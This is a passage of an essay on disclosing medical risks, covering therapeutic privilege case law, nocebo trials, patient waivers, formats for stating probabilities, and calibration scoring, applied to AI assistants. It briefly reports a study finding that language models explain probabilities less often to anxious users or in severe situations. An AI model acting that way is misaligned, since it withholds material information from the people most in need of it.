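In *Canterbury v Spence*, the American case about back surgery, the court accepted that learning of a risk occasionally leaves patients too distraught to decide rationally, hinders their treatment or harms them psychologically. A doctor may then stay silent, but only if it is sound medical judgment that the information would threaten the patient's well-being, and the doctor reasonably foresees a "menacing" reaction. The doctor may still have to tell a close relative. If the patient sues, the doctor must produce evidence that staying silent was justified, partly because nobody else is likely to have any.

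Dr Spence did not meet these conditions. The court found no evidence that Jerry Canterbury's emotional makeup justified concealing the risk of paralysis. Canterbury was nineteen, then legally a minor, so Spence could have told his mother. She testified that when she asked, Spence said the operation was no more serious than any other.

In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court said that a doctor may withhold a risk if he reasonably considers that disclosure would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health". The case did not depend on this exception, so the judges left its scope open. *The Changing Face of Pre-Operative Medical Disclosure*, a law article on the decision, infers that the harm must go beyond the anxiety and stress that many people feel before surgery, and that the doctor would have to show that it threatened the particular patient. That would rule out much well-meant reticence.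 Dr McLellan, for instance, decided against a further scan because she felt that the earlier ones were making Mrs Montgomery anxious about the size of her baby.

### Why a likely refusal does not count as harm

Both courts said that doctors may not stay silent merely because an informed patient might refuse treatment. One reason is that if doctors could withhold any risk that might lead to a refusal, the privilege would exempt most of the risks that the duty of disclosure is meant to cover. The court in *Canterbury* warned that a loose privilege "might devour the disclosure rule itself".

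In the operation case, a surgeon who kept quiet about the risk so that the violinist would agree to surgery would replace her values with the surgeon's own.

The harm must therefore come from the information itself, not from the choice it leads to. Cave (2017), in *The ill-informed*, describes a Hawaiian case of this kind, *Nishi v Hartwell*. A man with chest pain and high blood pressure needed a test for an aneurysm. Because he was already very frightened, his doctors did not tell him that the drugs used in the test could paralyse him. The drugs did paralyse him, but the court accepted the privilege.

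The distinction is harder to maintain in *Battersby v Tottman*, an Australian case that Cave also discusses. A doctor did not tell a woman with psychosis that her medicine could damage her eyesight. If she had known, she would probably have stopped taking it, which would have put her at significant risk of suicide. The court accepted the doctor's silence even though the harm would have come through her own choice. However, there was real doubt about her ability to make that choice, unlike Mrs Montgomery's.

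### Whether the exception should survive

Cave calls the exception "obfuscatory, unnecessary and unjustified" in England and Wales because other rules already cover the cases where withholding information is legitimate. Patients can decline details they don't want, and doctors can treat an unconscious patient out of necessity. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers people who can't weigh the information, perhaps including Mrs Battersby. The exception is therefore left to apply mainly to people who could decide for themselves. Cave adds that other professions have no such exception. A barrister, for example, can't hide the risk of losing a case from a client, even if the news might cause a breakdown.

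The American Medical Association gave up therapeutic privilege in June 2006 (O'Reilly, 2006, *AMA: Doctors Must Tell Patients the Whole Story*). Under its current guidance, it is "ethically unacceptable" to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency where the patient can't make an informed decision. The doctor should pass the information on once the emergency is over. Doctors may also spread bad news over several conversations, but they should follow a definite plan so that the delay does not become permanent. The guidance is an ethical code, and some American states still recognise the privilege in law.

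Hadskis (2018), in *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception*, accepts that the privilege may be necessary in truly exceptional cases but wants courts to limit it strictly. He objects to the Supreme Court of Canada's vague wording, which lets doctors withhold or generalise risks when they believe a patient is "unable to cope".

Singapore's Court of Appeal adopted a test based on *Montgomery* in 2017 but interpreted therapeutic privilege in a new way. In *How should the 'privilege' in therapeutic privilege be conceived*, Menon, Entwistle and colleagues consider what this means for people with borderline mental capacity. In *The Trojan Horse of Therapeutic Privilege in Hii Chii Kok*, Koh criticises the ruling as a way for paternalism to return.

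Patients whose capacity is borderline are probably the best argument for keeping the privilege, because declaring someone incapable seems a drastic way to avoid telling them one frightening fact. Cave replies that a finding of incapacity applies only to the decision in question, and that the person should still take as full a part in it as possible. That seems a better safeguard than letting a doctor decide alone and in secret, though it depends on the country's capacity law being as developed as England's.

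### When expecting a side effect helps to cause it

The strongest evidence for leaving a risk unsaid comes from research on the nocebo effect, in which expecting a side effect helps to cause it. Telling patients about a side effect can therefore harm them whatever they decide.

In *Finasteride 5 mg and Sexual Side Effects*, Mondaini and colleagues (2007) tested this by varying what they told patients. They gave finasteride, a drug for an enlarged prostate, to 120 sexually active men for a year without telling them its name. They told a random half that it could cause erectile dysfunction, lower libido and problems with ejaculation, but that these were uncommon. Among the 107 men who finished, 24 of the 55 who were warned (44%) reported at least one sexual side effect, compared with 8 of the 52 who were not (15%). For erectile dysfunction alone, the rates were 31% and 10%.

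The difference is large, but the trial was small and relied on what the men reported. Men who had heard the warning knew what to look for and may have found sexual problems easier to mention. The trial also had no placebo group, so even the 15% includes problems that finasteride did not cause.

SAMSON, a British trial of statins, separated these causes more carefully. Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. Wood, Howard and colleagues (2020), in *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment to Assess Side Effects*, recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects that began within two weeks. Each participant received four months' supply of a statin, four of an identical placebo and four empty bottles, in random order. They scored their symptoms every day on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin.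 Placebo therefore reproduced about nine tenths of the increase in symptoms:

(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

Because SAMSON included months without tablets, it could subtract the aches people would have had anyway, which larger studies usually can't do. *Effect of Statin Therapy on Muscle Symptoms* (Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, 2022) pooled 19 blinded trials with almost 124,000 participants. Muscle pain or weakness affected 27.1% of people on statins and 26.6% on placebo, so statins caused very little of it. These figures don't show how much of the rest was a nocebo effect and how much was ordinary aches.

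*Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Haas et al., 2022), a meta-analysis of 12 trials with about 45,000 participants, has the same limitation. After the first injection, 35% of people on placebo reported general symptoms such as headache or fatigue, compared with 46% of those who had the vaccine. Haas and colleagues attributed 76% of the vaccine group's symptoms to nocebo responses. That figure is better read as an upper limit, since many people have a headache in any given week.

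Of these studies, only the finasteride trial randomly varied whether patients heard about a side effect. The others suggest that expectation or ordinary illness accounts for many reported symptoms, but they don't show how many people would have avoided symptoms if their doctors had said nothing. SAMSON's participants had already had a bad experience with statins, so they may have been unusually prone to symptoms caused by expectation.

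The evidence for the nocebo effect also concerns symptoms that people feel and report, such as pain, tiredness and loss of desire. In the operation case, a warning might make a patient notice more tingling afterwards, but it would hardly change the 1 in 200 chance of permanent nerve injury. So the nocebo effect gives an assistant little reason to keep quiet about the most serious irreducible risks.

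The hardest cases are side effects like those of finasteride, which suggestion can bring on and which matter a great deal to many men. Even an accurate figure is awkward to give, because the 15% rate applied to men who had not heard about the side effects and may no longer apply to a man once an assistant has told him about them.

### Saying it differently

Several researchers have looked for a way to reduce nocebo effects without hiding risks. *To Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth, May Do Patients Harm* (Wells and Kaptchuk, 2012) proposes "contextualized informed consent". Doctors would tailor what they say about side effects to the patient, the illness and the type of side effect, and give less detail about vague symptoms that expectation could easily produce.

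Another method is to change only the wording. O'Connor, Pennie and Dales (1996), in *Framing Effects on Expectations, Decisions, and Side Effects Experienced*, gave patients with chronic heart or lung disease information about a flu vaccine. Patients who read what percentage of people had no side effects reported fewer general side effects and missed less work than those who read what percentage had them. The wording did not noticeably affect whether patients chose the vaccine.

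*Nocebo Phenomena in Medicine* (Häuser, Hansen and Enck, 2012) suggests asking patients whether they would prefer not to hear about mild or passing side effects. The doctor would still describe severe and irreversible ones. This is a limited waiver, and it is easier to defend than tailoring because the patient knows that some risks have been left out.

A practical drawback of tailoring is that people can't recognise a side effect they have never heard of. Muscle pain on a statin is usually harmless, but in rare cases it is a sign of serious muscle breakdown, and a patient who doesn't know this may keep taking the tablets. Patients may also find the omitted side effects in the leaflet and trust their doctor less. And somebody has to guess who is suggestible, and could easily end up telling less to people who seem nervous or poorly educated. Positive wording avoids these problems, but it raises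 the question of when a choice of words becomes manipulation.

An assistant could instead explain the nocebo effect. It could tell someone starting a statin that muscle aches are common, that the tablets cause only a small share of them, and that severe or unexplained pain needs medical attention. Six months after SAMSON ended, half the participants were taking statins again. This suggests that more information can sometimes undo a nocebo effect, although the participants had seen a year of their own results, which is probably more convincing than a sentence from an assistant.

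### Whether an assistant could claim the privilege

Therapeutic privilege requires a medical judgment about one patient, which an assistant that has not examined the user is poorly equipped to make. The assistant usually has no relative to consult, and it can't be sure of another conversation in which to disclose what it withheld. A doctor who withholds a risk may have to defend the decision in court, but an assistant's decision may leave no record that anyone would think to check, because a user who never hears about a risk wouldn't know to complain.

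The company behind the assistant can answer to a court, but it would be defending a general policy. Cave describes an English case, *AB v Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust*, in which hospitals had kept tissue from dead children without their parents' consent. The hospitals argued that telling the parents would have caused distress that could lead to psychiatric harm. The judge rejected this argument, partly because nobody appeared to have made that assessment case by case. A company that trained its assistant to hide frightening risks from anxious users would face much the same criticism.

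An assistant may know a user's fears better than a surgeon does, for example if the user has told it about panic attacks for months before asking about an operation. The assistant then has good reason to begin with what usually happens and offer to take the risks one at a time. But the user's anxiety is a weak reason to conceal a risk of nerve damage, because fear of an operation is common and often sensible. Also, if people knew that an assistant hid serious risks from those it considered fragile, nobody could fully believe it when it said that a treatment had no serious risks, and anxious people would lose a source of reassurance.

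OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec rejects false comfort in an example where a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. It marks one reply as a violation because the assistant lies to reduce the user's anxiety, saying that she surely will if the user is truly sorry. In the approved reply, the assistant sympathizes, admits that it can't predict what she will do, and offers to discuss how people rebuild trust.

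Saying something false is worse than leaving out a medical risk, so the example alone doesn't settle the matter. But therapeutic privilege also means deliberately withholding material information, which the document counted as lying by omission. Its default was therefore stricter than English law, which allows therapeutic privilege. Only an explicit instruction could override that default, so it still applied to a user who merely sounded frightened.

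An assistant has much better grounds for staying silent about a risk in an emergency, or for putting off the details until later. Suppose someone writes that their father has collapsed and isn't breathing. Chest compressions often break ribs even when done properly, so the risk is irreducible, but the first reply should leave this out and say to call an ambulance and start compressions. If the user stops because something cracked, the assistant should explain that this is common and that they should carry on. In less urgent conversations, it can postpone details if it says there is more to discuss and gives those details before the user commits to anything.

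### When the user asks not to know

A waiver leaves the decision with the user. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear that they don't want to, and compared such a patient to someone who ignores the leaflet in a medicine packet. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow (RCPSG) advises doctors to explore this wish and record it. The AMA tells doctors to honour such requests when they seem genuine, and to ask about preferences before the information arrives. Cave thinks patients must still know the basic nature of the procedure, because otherwise their consent is not valid.

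Users seldom say clearly which risks they want left unsaid. Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare surgery with physiotherapy and adds "no warnings, please". They are probably tired of being told to consult a professional. The assistant should drop the general cautions but state the 1 in 200 chance of nerve damage in one plain clause, because it is part of the comparison they asked for. If the user then says they meant the complications too, the assistant should stop mentioning them.

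A user who says "Do not tell me the odds" is declining numbers, but may still be willing to hear that surgery can permanently damage a nerve. An assistant can describe the injury and leave out its probability. It should not then call the operation safe or recommend it as though it had no risk, because the user has not asked to be misled. Someone who has already decided and is waiting for surgery the next morning may want no reminder at all. The case for respecting that wish is stronger because the information is less likely to affect their decision.

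A person may also waive disclosure before knowing what kind of risk is involved. The violinist might say "skip the risks" while thinking of a scar and a sore week. That is weak evidence that she agrees not to hear about the risk of permanently losing feeling in her hand. The assistant can't explain exactly what she would be choosing not to hear without telling her, but it can describe the general kind of risk: "One rare complication is permanent and could affect how you use your hand. Do you want to hear about it?"

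Even this question tells her something she asked not to hear. Someone who thinks the right not to know is absolute would object, and for a person with severe health anxiety the question might be as bad as the answer. Asking still seems justified while the choice is open and the harm is serious and permanent, because she can then refuse the details knowing roughly what she is refusing. The assistant should ask only once, because asking repeatedly would not respect her waiver.

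Memory can make a waiver last longer than the user may have intended. A user might write "never give me safety warnings" during a conversation about hiking, and the assistant might store it as a general preference. Months later, the same user asks whether to take two medicines together. A patient's waiver normally concerns a treatment under discussion, but this one would apply to a question the user had not thought of. The assistant should treat the stored preference as good evidence of the style the user likes, but only weak evidence that they would want to go unwarned about a new and serious risk. It could say, "You asked me to skip warnings, but these two can interact dangerously", and let the user confirm or change the setting.

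The drug interaction is also avoidable, like bromide poisoning, so the assistant has more reason to mention it than to mention nerve damage.

A waiver also covers only the person who makes it. If the violinist is asking on behalf of her father, she can decline to read about complications herself, but she can't decline for him. The assistant could offer to put the risks in a separate note that he can open or ignore.

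## How people understand stated probabilities

An assistant that mentions a risk still has to choose how to state it. Two accurate statements of the same probability can give readers quite different impressions, and some statements mislead most readers.

Much of the best evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of experiments on presenting health numbers to the public. The reviewers found 316 articles on probabilities alone and published their results in several parts. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) explains that the field had grown so large that a major 2021 review covered only selected topics. The reviewers graded the evidence for each conclusion as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient. A strong grade means that good experiments agree, but sometimes there are only two. The search for studies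 ended in 2020.

### Relative and absolute risk

In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots in the legs or lungs. It wrote to 190,000 general practitioners, pharmacists and directors of public health and made an emergency announcement to the media. Many women stopped taking the pill, although the chance of a clot had risen only from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000.

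"Doubled" describes a relative risk, which is the ratio of one chance to another. The absolute risk is the chance itself, and here it rose by 1 in 7,000. The ratio alone does not show how large the change in absolute risk is. Among 7,000 women, doubling a 1 in 7,000 risk adds one case, while doubling a 1 in 10 risk adds 700.

An estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. Pregnancy carries about twice the clotting risk of the third-generation pills, or roughly 4 in 7,000, so a woman who stopped taking the pill to avoid a clot and then became pregnant had increased her risk. Women could not tell from the word "doubled" how alarmed to be. Still, it is hard to know how many would have acted differently if they had heard the absolute figures, since an emergency announcement is alarming whatever numbers it contains.

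Experiments confirm that relative figures impress people more. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug that reduces the share of patients with problems from 30% to 15%. People think such a drug is more effective when they read that it cuts problems by 50%. The review rates this evidence as strong, although it consists of two findings. It also reports moderate to strong evidence that relative figures have more influence on what people intend to do.

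Relative risk figures sway doctors too. In *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, physicians rated a treatment as more effective, and were more willing to prescribe it, when they saw the relative reduction in risk, even if they also saw the baseline risk. An assistant therefore can't fully correct the impression a relative figure gives by adding the baseline afterwards, and would do better to start with the absolute numbers.

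The baseline is also useful when a drug raises the risk of a problem that people can also have without it. Benda and colleagues report two experiments in which people worried less about a side effect when they read that 10 in 100 people would have it anyway and 3 more would have it because of the drug, compared with when they read the totals of 10 in 100 and 13 in 100. An assistant could likewise say that about 266 in 1,000 people in the statin trials had muscle symptoms on placebo, and that the statin added about 5 more.

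In the operation example, relative risk is undefined because physiotherapy carries no risk of nerve damage, so calculating it would mean dividing by zero. But if a new surgical technique halved the risk, its makers could truthfully advertise "50% less nerve damage", even though it would spare one patient in 400.

### Survival and mortality

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues, 1982) reports a well-known framing experiment in which 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. At the time, radiation gave patients a better chance of surviving the first weeks, and surgery gave them a better chance in the long run. Some participants read the outcomes as chances of living and others as chances of dying. All three groups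 found surgery substantially more attractive when they read the chances of living. Among the physicians, according to Statistics.com's *Puzzle*, 84% chose surgery after reading that 90% of patients survived the first month, but only 50% did after reading that 10% died in that month.

Later research mostly agrees. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that people are more willing to choose a treatment when they read how many patients it helps rather than how many it fails. They are less willing when they read how many it harms rather than how many it spares. The effect on how likely a harm seems is less consistent. In four of eight experiments, readers thought a harm was more likely when they read the chance that it would happen rather than the chance that it wouldn't. The wording made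 no difference in the other four. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) re-examines the lung cancer problem because of results that reverse the classic pattern, and looks for the cause of the reversal in how researchers formulate the decision.

Nearly all of these choices are about imaginary illnesses. In the flu-vaccine trial described earlier, where the injection was real, the wording made no noticeable difference to patients' choices. Illness and habit probably matter more to such a decision than wording does. It is still sensible for an assistant to give both halves of the figure, for example that 5 of 1,000 patients have permanent nerve damage and 995 do not.

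Survival figures can mislead more seriously in questions about screening. Suppose a man will die of a cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they diagnose it from his symptoms at 67, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If a screening test finds it at 60, he survives for ten and counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70. A user who asks whether to have a screening test needs to know how many people die of the disease with and without screening.

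### Counts and denominators

UXmatters' *The Impact Number Formats Have on Judgment and Decision Making* (2011) describes an experiment in which people rated a risk of 1,286 in 10,000 as greater than a risk of 24 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as large. The usual explanation is that readers react to the number of victims and neglect the denominator, the size of the group the victims come from.

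The result is well known but not firmly established. Ancker and colleagues judged the evidence comparing larger and smaller denominators insufficient because its nine findings conflict. Only one of the five findings on how likely an event seemed showed a difference.

They found much better evidence about chances written as "1 in X". In 16 findings, readers thought a chance written this way was larger or more worrying than the same chance written as a percentage or as a count out of 100 or 1,000. Six findings showed no difference. The effect also appears outside medicine. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024), 76.5% of participants who read an increase as "1 in X" called it high or very high, compared with 54.1% of those who read it as a percentage.

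A risk of "1 in 200" can seem worse than the same risk written as "5 in 1,000". If readers looked only at the first number, 5 in 1,000 would seem worse. Perhaps "1 in 200" makes readers picture a single person, who could be them.

The 1 in X format also makes chances harder to compare. Many people need a moment to see that 1 in 200 is a greater risk than 1 in 350. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from counts out of 100 or 1,000 than from 1 in X. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports that sums are also easier when every count has the same denominator.

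Extra digits rarely help. In a large experiment, people remembered whole percentages best, and their recall got worse with each decimal place. An assistant that finds 0.487% in a medical paper should normally round it to 5 in 1,000, especially since the next study will probably give a slightly different figure.

### Words such as "common" and "rare"

The European Commission gives fixed meanings to the words that describe how often side effects occur in drug leaflets. "Common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, "uncommon" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and "rare" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Most readers don't know these definitions, and in everyday speech "common" describes something that happens often.

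Ancker and colleagues report that, across twelve high-quality findings, people thought side effects were more likely or more worrying when they read the official word than when they read the matching number. In eight of ten findings, words also influenced what people said they would do more than numbers did. People may be less willing to take a drug whose side effects are described as "rare" than one whose side effects are described as affecting 0.1% of patients, even though officials using the word mean to reassure them.

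The direction of readers' errors is harder to predict for words outside the official list. In one experiment, verbal descriptions made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower. A word such as "unlikely" might cover anything from 1% to 40%, and the reader has to guess which part of that range the writer meant.

Adding a number largely solves this problem. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people that tested how well readers' interpretations matched an official scale of probability terms. Numbers, whether alone or beside words, did better than words alone on all three measures. Both formats also helped readers tell low probabilities from high ones. So an assistant can call nerve damage uncommon, provided it also gives the figure.

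### The operation case in three formats

An assistant could accurately describe the same risk of permanent nerve damage as "1 in 200", "5 in 1,000" or "uncommon".

"1 in 200" is brief, but it will probably make the damage seem more likely than "5 in 1,000" would. That doesn't make it wrong, because the experiments on perceived risk compare how large a chance seems in different formats, and nobody can say how large a 1 in 200 chance ought to feel. A more definite drawback is that the user must compare it with an 80% chance of relief, which uses a different scale.

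Stating the risk as "5 in 1,000" lets the user compare benefits and harms on the same scale. Of 1,000 people who have the operation, 800 get relief from pain and 5 have permanent nerve damage. Of 1,000 who have physiotherapy, 500 get relief and none have nerve damage from it. Surgery therefore relieves 300 more people and injures 5, and the threshold of 60 worked out earlier is based on this comparison. In experiments, "0.5%" gives much the same impression as "5 in 1,000", although a hurried reader could miss the decimal point and see 5%.

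"Uncommon" on its own is the worst choice. Readers will probably overestimate the risk, and the violinist can't weigh it against the use of her hand without knowing roughly how likely it is.

### Natural frequencies

Test results cause a different kind of misunderstanding because they involve one probability that depends on another. Suppose that 1% of people have an illness. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it and for 9% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive wants to know the chance that they are ill. Many people answer about 90%, but they have confused the chance that an ill person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. The correct calculation uses Bayes' rule:

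(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

The same problem looks much simpler in counts of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 89 also test positive. That makes 98 positive results, and 9 of those people are ill:

9 / (9 + 89) ≈ 0.09

The counts make it easy to see why the answer is so low. There are so many healthy people that even a small error rate among them produces far more positive results than the illness does. The reader also has less arithmetic to do, because the 9 and the 89 already reflect how rare the illness is.

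Counts of this kind are called natural frequencies. In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students a series of such problems in both formats. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. Later studies in medicine found similar or larger gains. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 7% of problems with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant from probabilities, but 87% could after learning to translate them into natural frequencies. That improvement came from the training as well as the format.

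The gain is smaller across the whole literature. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) reviewed twenty years of experiments in their meta-analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) summarizes the result: average success rose from 4% with probabilities to 24% with natural frequencies, so about three quarters of people still got the answer wrong. Many participants in Weber and colleagues' own study turned the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation.

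Wording may explain part of the variation. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population. Natural frequencies helped only when the problem was also clearly written. In one problem, 15 of 10,000 pregnant women are carrying a child with Down syndrome, and 12 of the 15 get a positive result on a screening test. In the usual wording, 799 out of every 9,985 "such women" without an affected child also test positive. In the clearer wording, "in addition to those 12 women", 799 of the remaining 9,985 test positive, so readers can see that they need to add the two numbers. Only 12 of the 811 positive results are correct. Sirota and colleagues also cite a study of such screening in which natural frequencies did not help pregnant women, their companions or midwives, and no midwife answered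 correctly.

The advantage of frequencies can even reverse. In *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, some problems gave data about a group of one size and asked about a group of another. Participants did better on these problems when the question asked for a probability than when it asked for a frequency. A percentage applies to a group of any size, but someone who knows that 9 of 98 people are ill has to do more arithmetic to find how many would be ill among 300.

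In all of these experiments, people had to work out the answer themselves. An assistant can do the calculation and tell the user that about 9 in 100 people with a positive result are ill. The counts are still worth showing, because a user who has just read that the test detects 90% of cases may find that answer hard to believe and can use the counts to check it.

### When a percentage does as well

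*Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), an article about explaining the risk of broken bones, recommends stating risks as counts of people, such as "X out of 100 people like you". It calls these counts natural frequencies and describes them as consistently easier to understand than percentages, though this may not always be true.

The evidence that counts help readers is much weaker for a single probability. Ancker and colleagues reserve "natural frequencies" for linked counts from one group of people, as in the test example, partly because using the term more loosely makes the research seem contradictory. When they compared percentages with counts out of 100 or 1,000 for single events, they found strong evidence that readers judge an event equally likely in either format. Findings conflicted on which format is easier to pick out or remember. In one of the better experiments, people found figures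 in a table more accurately when the figures were percentages.

Saying who a figure applies to matters more than whether it is written as a count or a percentage. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write information for patients, approves of both "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" and the same sentence with "10%". It objects to "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because this doesn't specify the people or the period. Using a count reminds the writer to name the people, but an assistant can also do this with a percentage, as in "0.5% of patients who have this operation".

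### Pictures

An icon array is a grid of small figures, some of them coloured to represent the people affected. It would show a 4% risk as 4 coloured figures among 96 white ones.

Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance seems smaller when people see a full grid of affected and unaffected figures instead of the number. The chance seems larger if the picture shows only the affected figures, such as 4 figures for a chance of 4 in 100. Bar charts that show only the people affected have the same problem. Adding a full grid to a count such as "4 in 100" does not change how likely the event seems, so an assistant that provides both is unlikely to alarm or reassure anyone unduly.

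The evidence is less clear on whether the grid helps people understand the number. In two good experiments, people who saw a full grid beside a count answered questions better. The grid made no difference in two others, and in a fifth, people who saw it remembered less. In two experiments, readers remembered grids of human figures better than grids of blocks. Animation and interactive features have not consistently worked better than a still picture.

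A picture of the operation risk would need 1,000 figures with 5 coloured, or 200 with 1 coloured. Either would take up much more space on a phone than the words "1 in 200", though a user who is struggling to imagine such a small chance might find the picture worthwhile.

### Time periods, comparisons and stories

A small risk can become a large one through repetition. In 1978 the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people that the chance of a disabling injury when driving without a seat belt was 0.00001 per trip, and told others that it was 0.33 over 50 years of driving. The figures agree if a person makes about 40,000 trips:

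1 − (1 − 0.00001)^40,000 ≈ 0.33

People who read the 50-year figure were more inclined to avoid the risk. Ancker and colleagues found only one good study that compared time periods for a health risk. Its participants judged a lifetime chance of disease to be much higher than a ten-year chance, but the lifetime number really was higher, so this wasn't necessarily an error. The risk of nerve damage in the operation case comes from a single event, so it needs no time period. For a drug that somebody will take for years, an assistant should give the risk over a stated period that matches the decision, such as the five years the person expects to take it.

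Writers often compare an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one, such as the chance of a car accident. In six findings, the comparison mostly made no difference to how likely the risk seemed. Comparisons may still reduce the effect of the order in which people read information. In one experiment, people worried more about side effects when they read about a treatment's benefits first, and adding comparison risks removed that effect. Studies of telling people the average risk for the population have had inconsistent results. People who learn that their own risk is above average often worry more, even if the risk is small.

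Stories have a clearer influence than comparisons. People think a side effect is more likely when the figure comes with a story about someone who had it, and most of the experiments found that stories also changed what readers intended to do. A story can make an injury easier to imagine, which the violinist may well want. But a vivid story about a damaged hand, told alongside a 1 in 200 risk, gives no sense of the 199 patients who were unharmed. If an assistant uses stories at all, it should include some about unharmed patients.

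### Low numeracy

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers. More numerate people tend to be less susceptible to framing, so many of the failures described here are probably worse among less numerate people.

*Beyond Fracture Probability* says that icon arrays considerably improve understanding even among people with very low numeracy. Research on test results provides some direct support for this. According to the editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues found that grids of natural frequencies helped patients with low numeracy more than other patients. Pictures may not always do so, since results on memory and comprehension are mixed.

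Better understanding may also leave the decision unchanged. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, a 2024 experiment, presented information about additional breast cancer treatment in several formats to women with high and low health literacy. Women who saw no probabilities rated the risk connected with hormone treatment at 7.3 on average, compared with 6.4 among those who saw the probabilities as a picture without a description. These ratings suggest that people who get no figure may imagine a greater risk than the real one. Yet neither the format nor the women's health literacy had a significant effect on which treatment they said they would choose.

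### What people do in real decisions

Researchers know much more about how people perceive risks than about how they act on them. Of the roughly 465 findings in the second of Ancker and colleagues' articles, 282 concern how likely or worrying a chance seemed, and only 67 concern behaviour or intentions. Most of those 67 rely on what participants said they did or would do. The reviewers found only one result on whether positive or negative framing changes actual behaviour. Pighin and colleagues (2023) also note that the evidence for 1 in X came from hypothetical scenarios.

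An AI company can therefore be fairly confident that "1 in 200" will make nerve damage seem more likely than "5 in 1,000". It has much less reason to expect more patients to choose physiotherapy because of the wording. People who face a real operation have more time, more advice and more reason to think carefully than volunteers in a ten-minute experiment. They may also be in pain or frightened, which makes numbers harder to take in.

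### How language models choose

Language models could in principle apply all of this research automatically, but there is little evidence on how well they do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on the narrower task of choosing a word from a fixed list to describe a given probability. The best, GPT-5.4, matched words to probabilities almost perfectly, but most of the others did much worse. Because the models had to answer with a word, the experiment cannot show whether they would have chosen a count of people instead, or given an absolute risk where a news report gave only a relative one.

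Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, which found that language models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If current assistants still do this, people asking about the gravest risks are the least likely to get a figure.

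## How an assistant can state a risk accurately

Saying that an operation harms "5 in 1,000" patients is clear, but it misleads people if the true rate is 20 in 1,000. One patient's result can't show which figure is right, because most patients would be unharmed at either rate. Researchers therefore judge many forecasts together.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An assistant is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. For example, about 10% of the events it gives a 10% chance will happen.

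The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. For each of n forecasts, p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose an assistant tells 200 people that a procedure has a 10% chance of a complication, and 30 of them have one. The gap is 0.9 for those 30 people and 0.1 for the other 170:

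(30 × 0.9² + 170 × 0.1²) / 200 = 0.1300

If the assistant had said 15%, the score would have been slightly better:

(30 × 0.85² + 170 × 0.15²) / 200 = 0.1275

More generally, if an event happens at a rate q and the assistant always says p, the score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The squared gap (p − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong rate, here 0.05², or 0.0025. It is zero only when p equals q, so an assistant can't improve its expected score by exaggerating a risk or playing it down. The remaining 0.1275 comes from nobody knowing which 30 people would have the complication.

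An assistant that could tell these people apart, an ability called discrimination, would do better. Suppose half are frail and have a 25% risk, while the other half have a 5% risk. Giving each group its own figure lowers the score to 0.1175. Saying 15% to everyone is also perfectly calibrated, but less useful.

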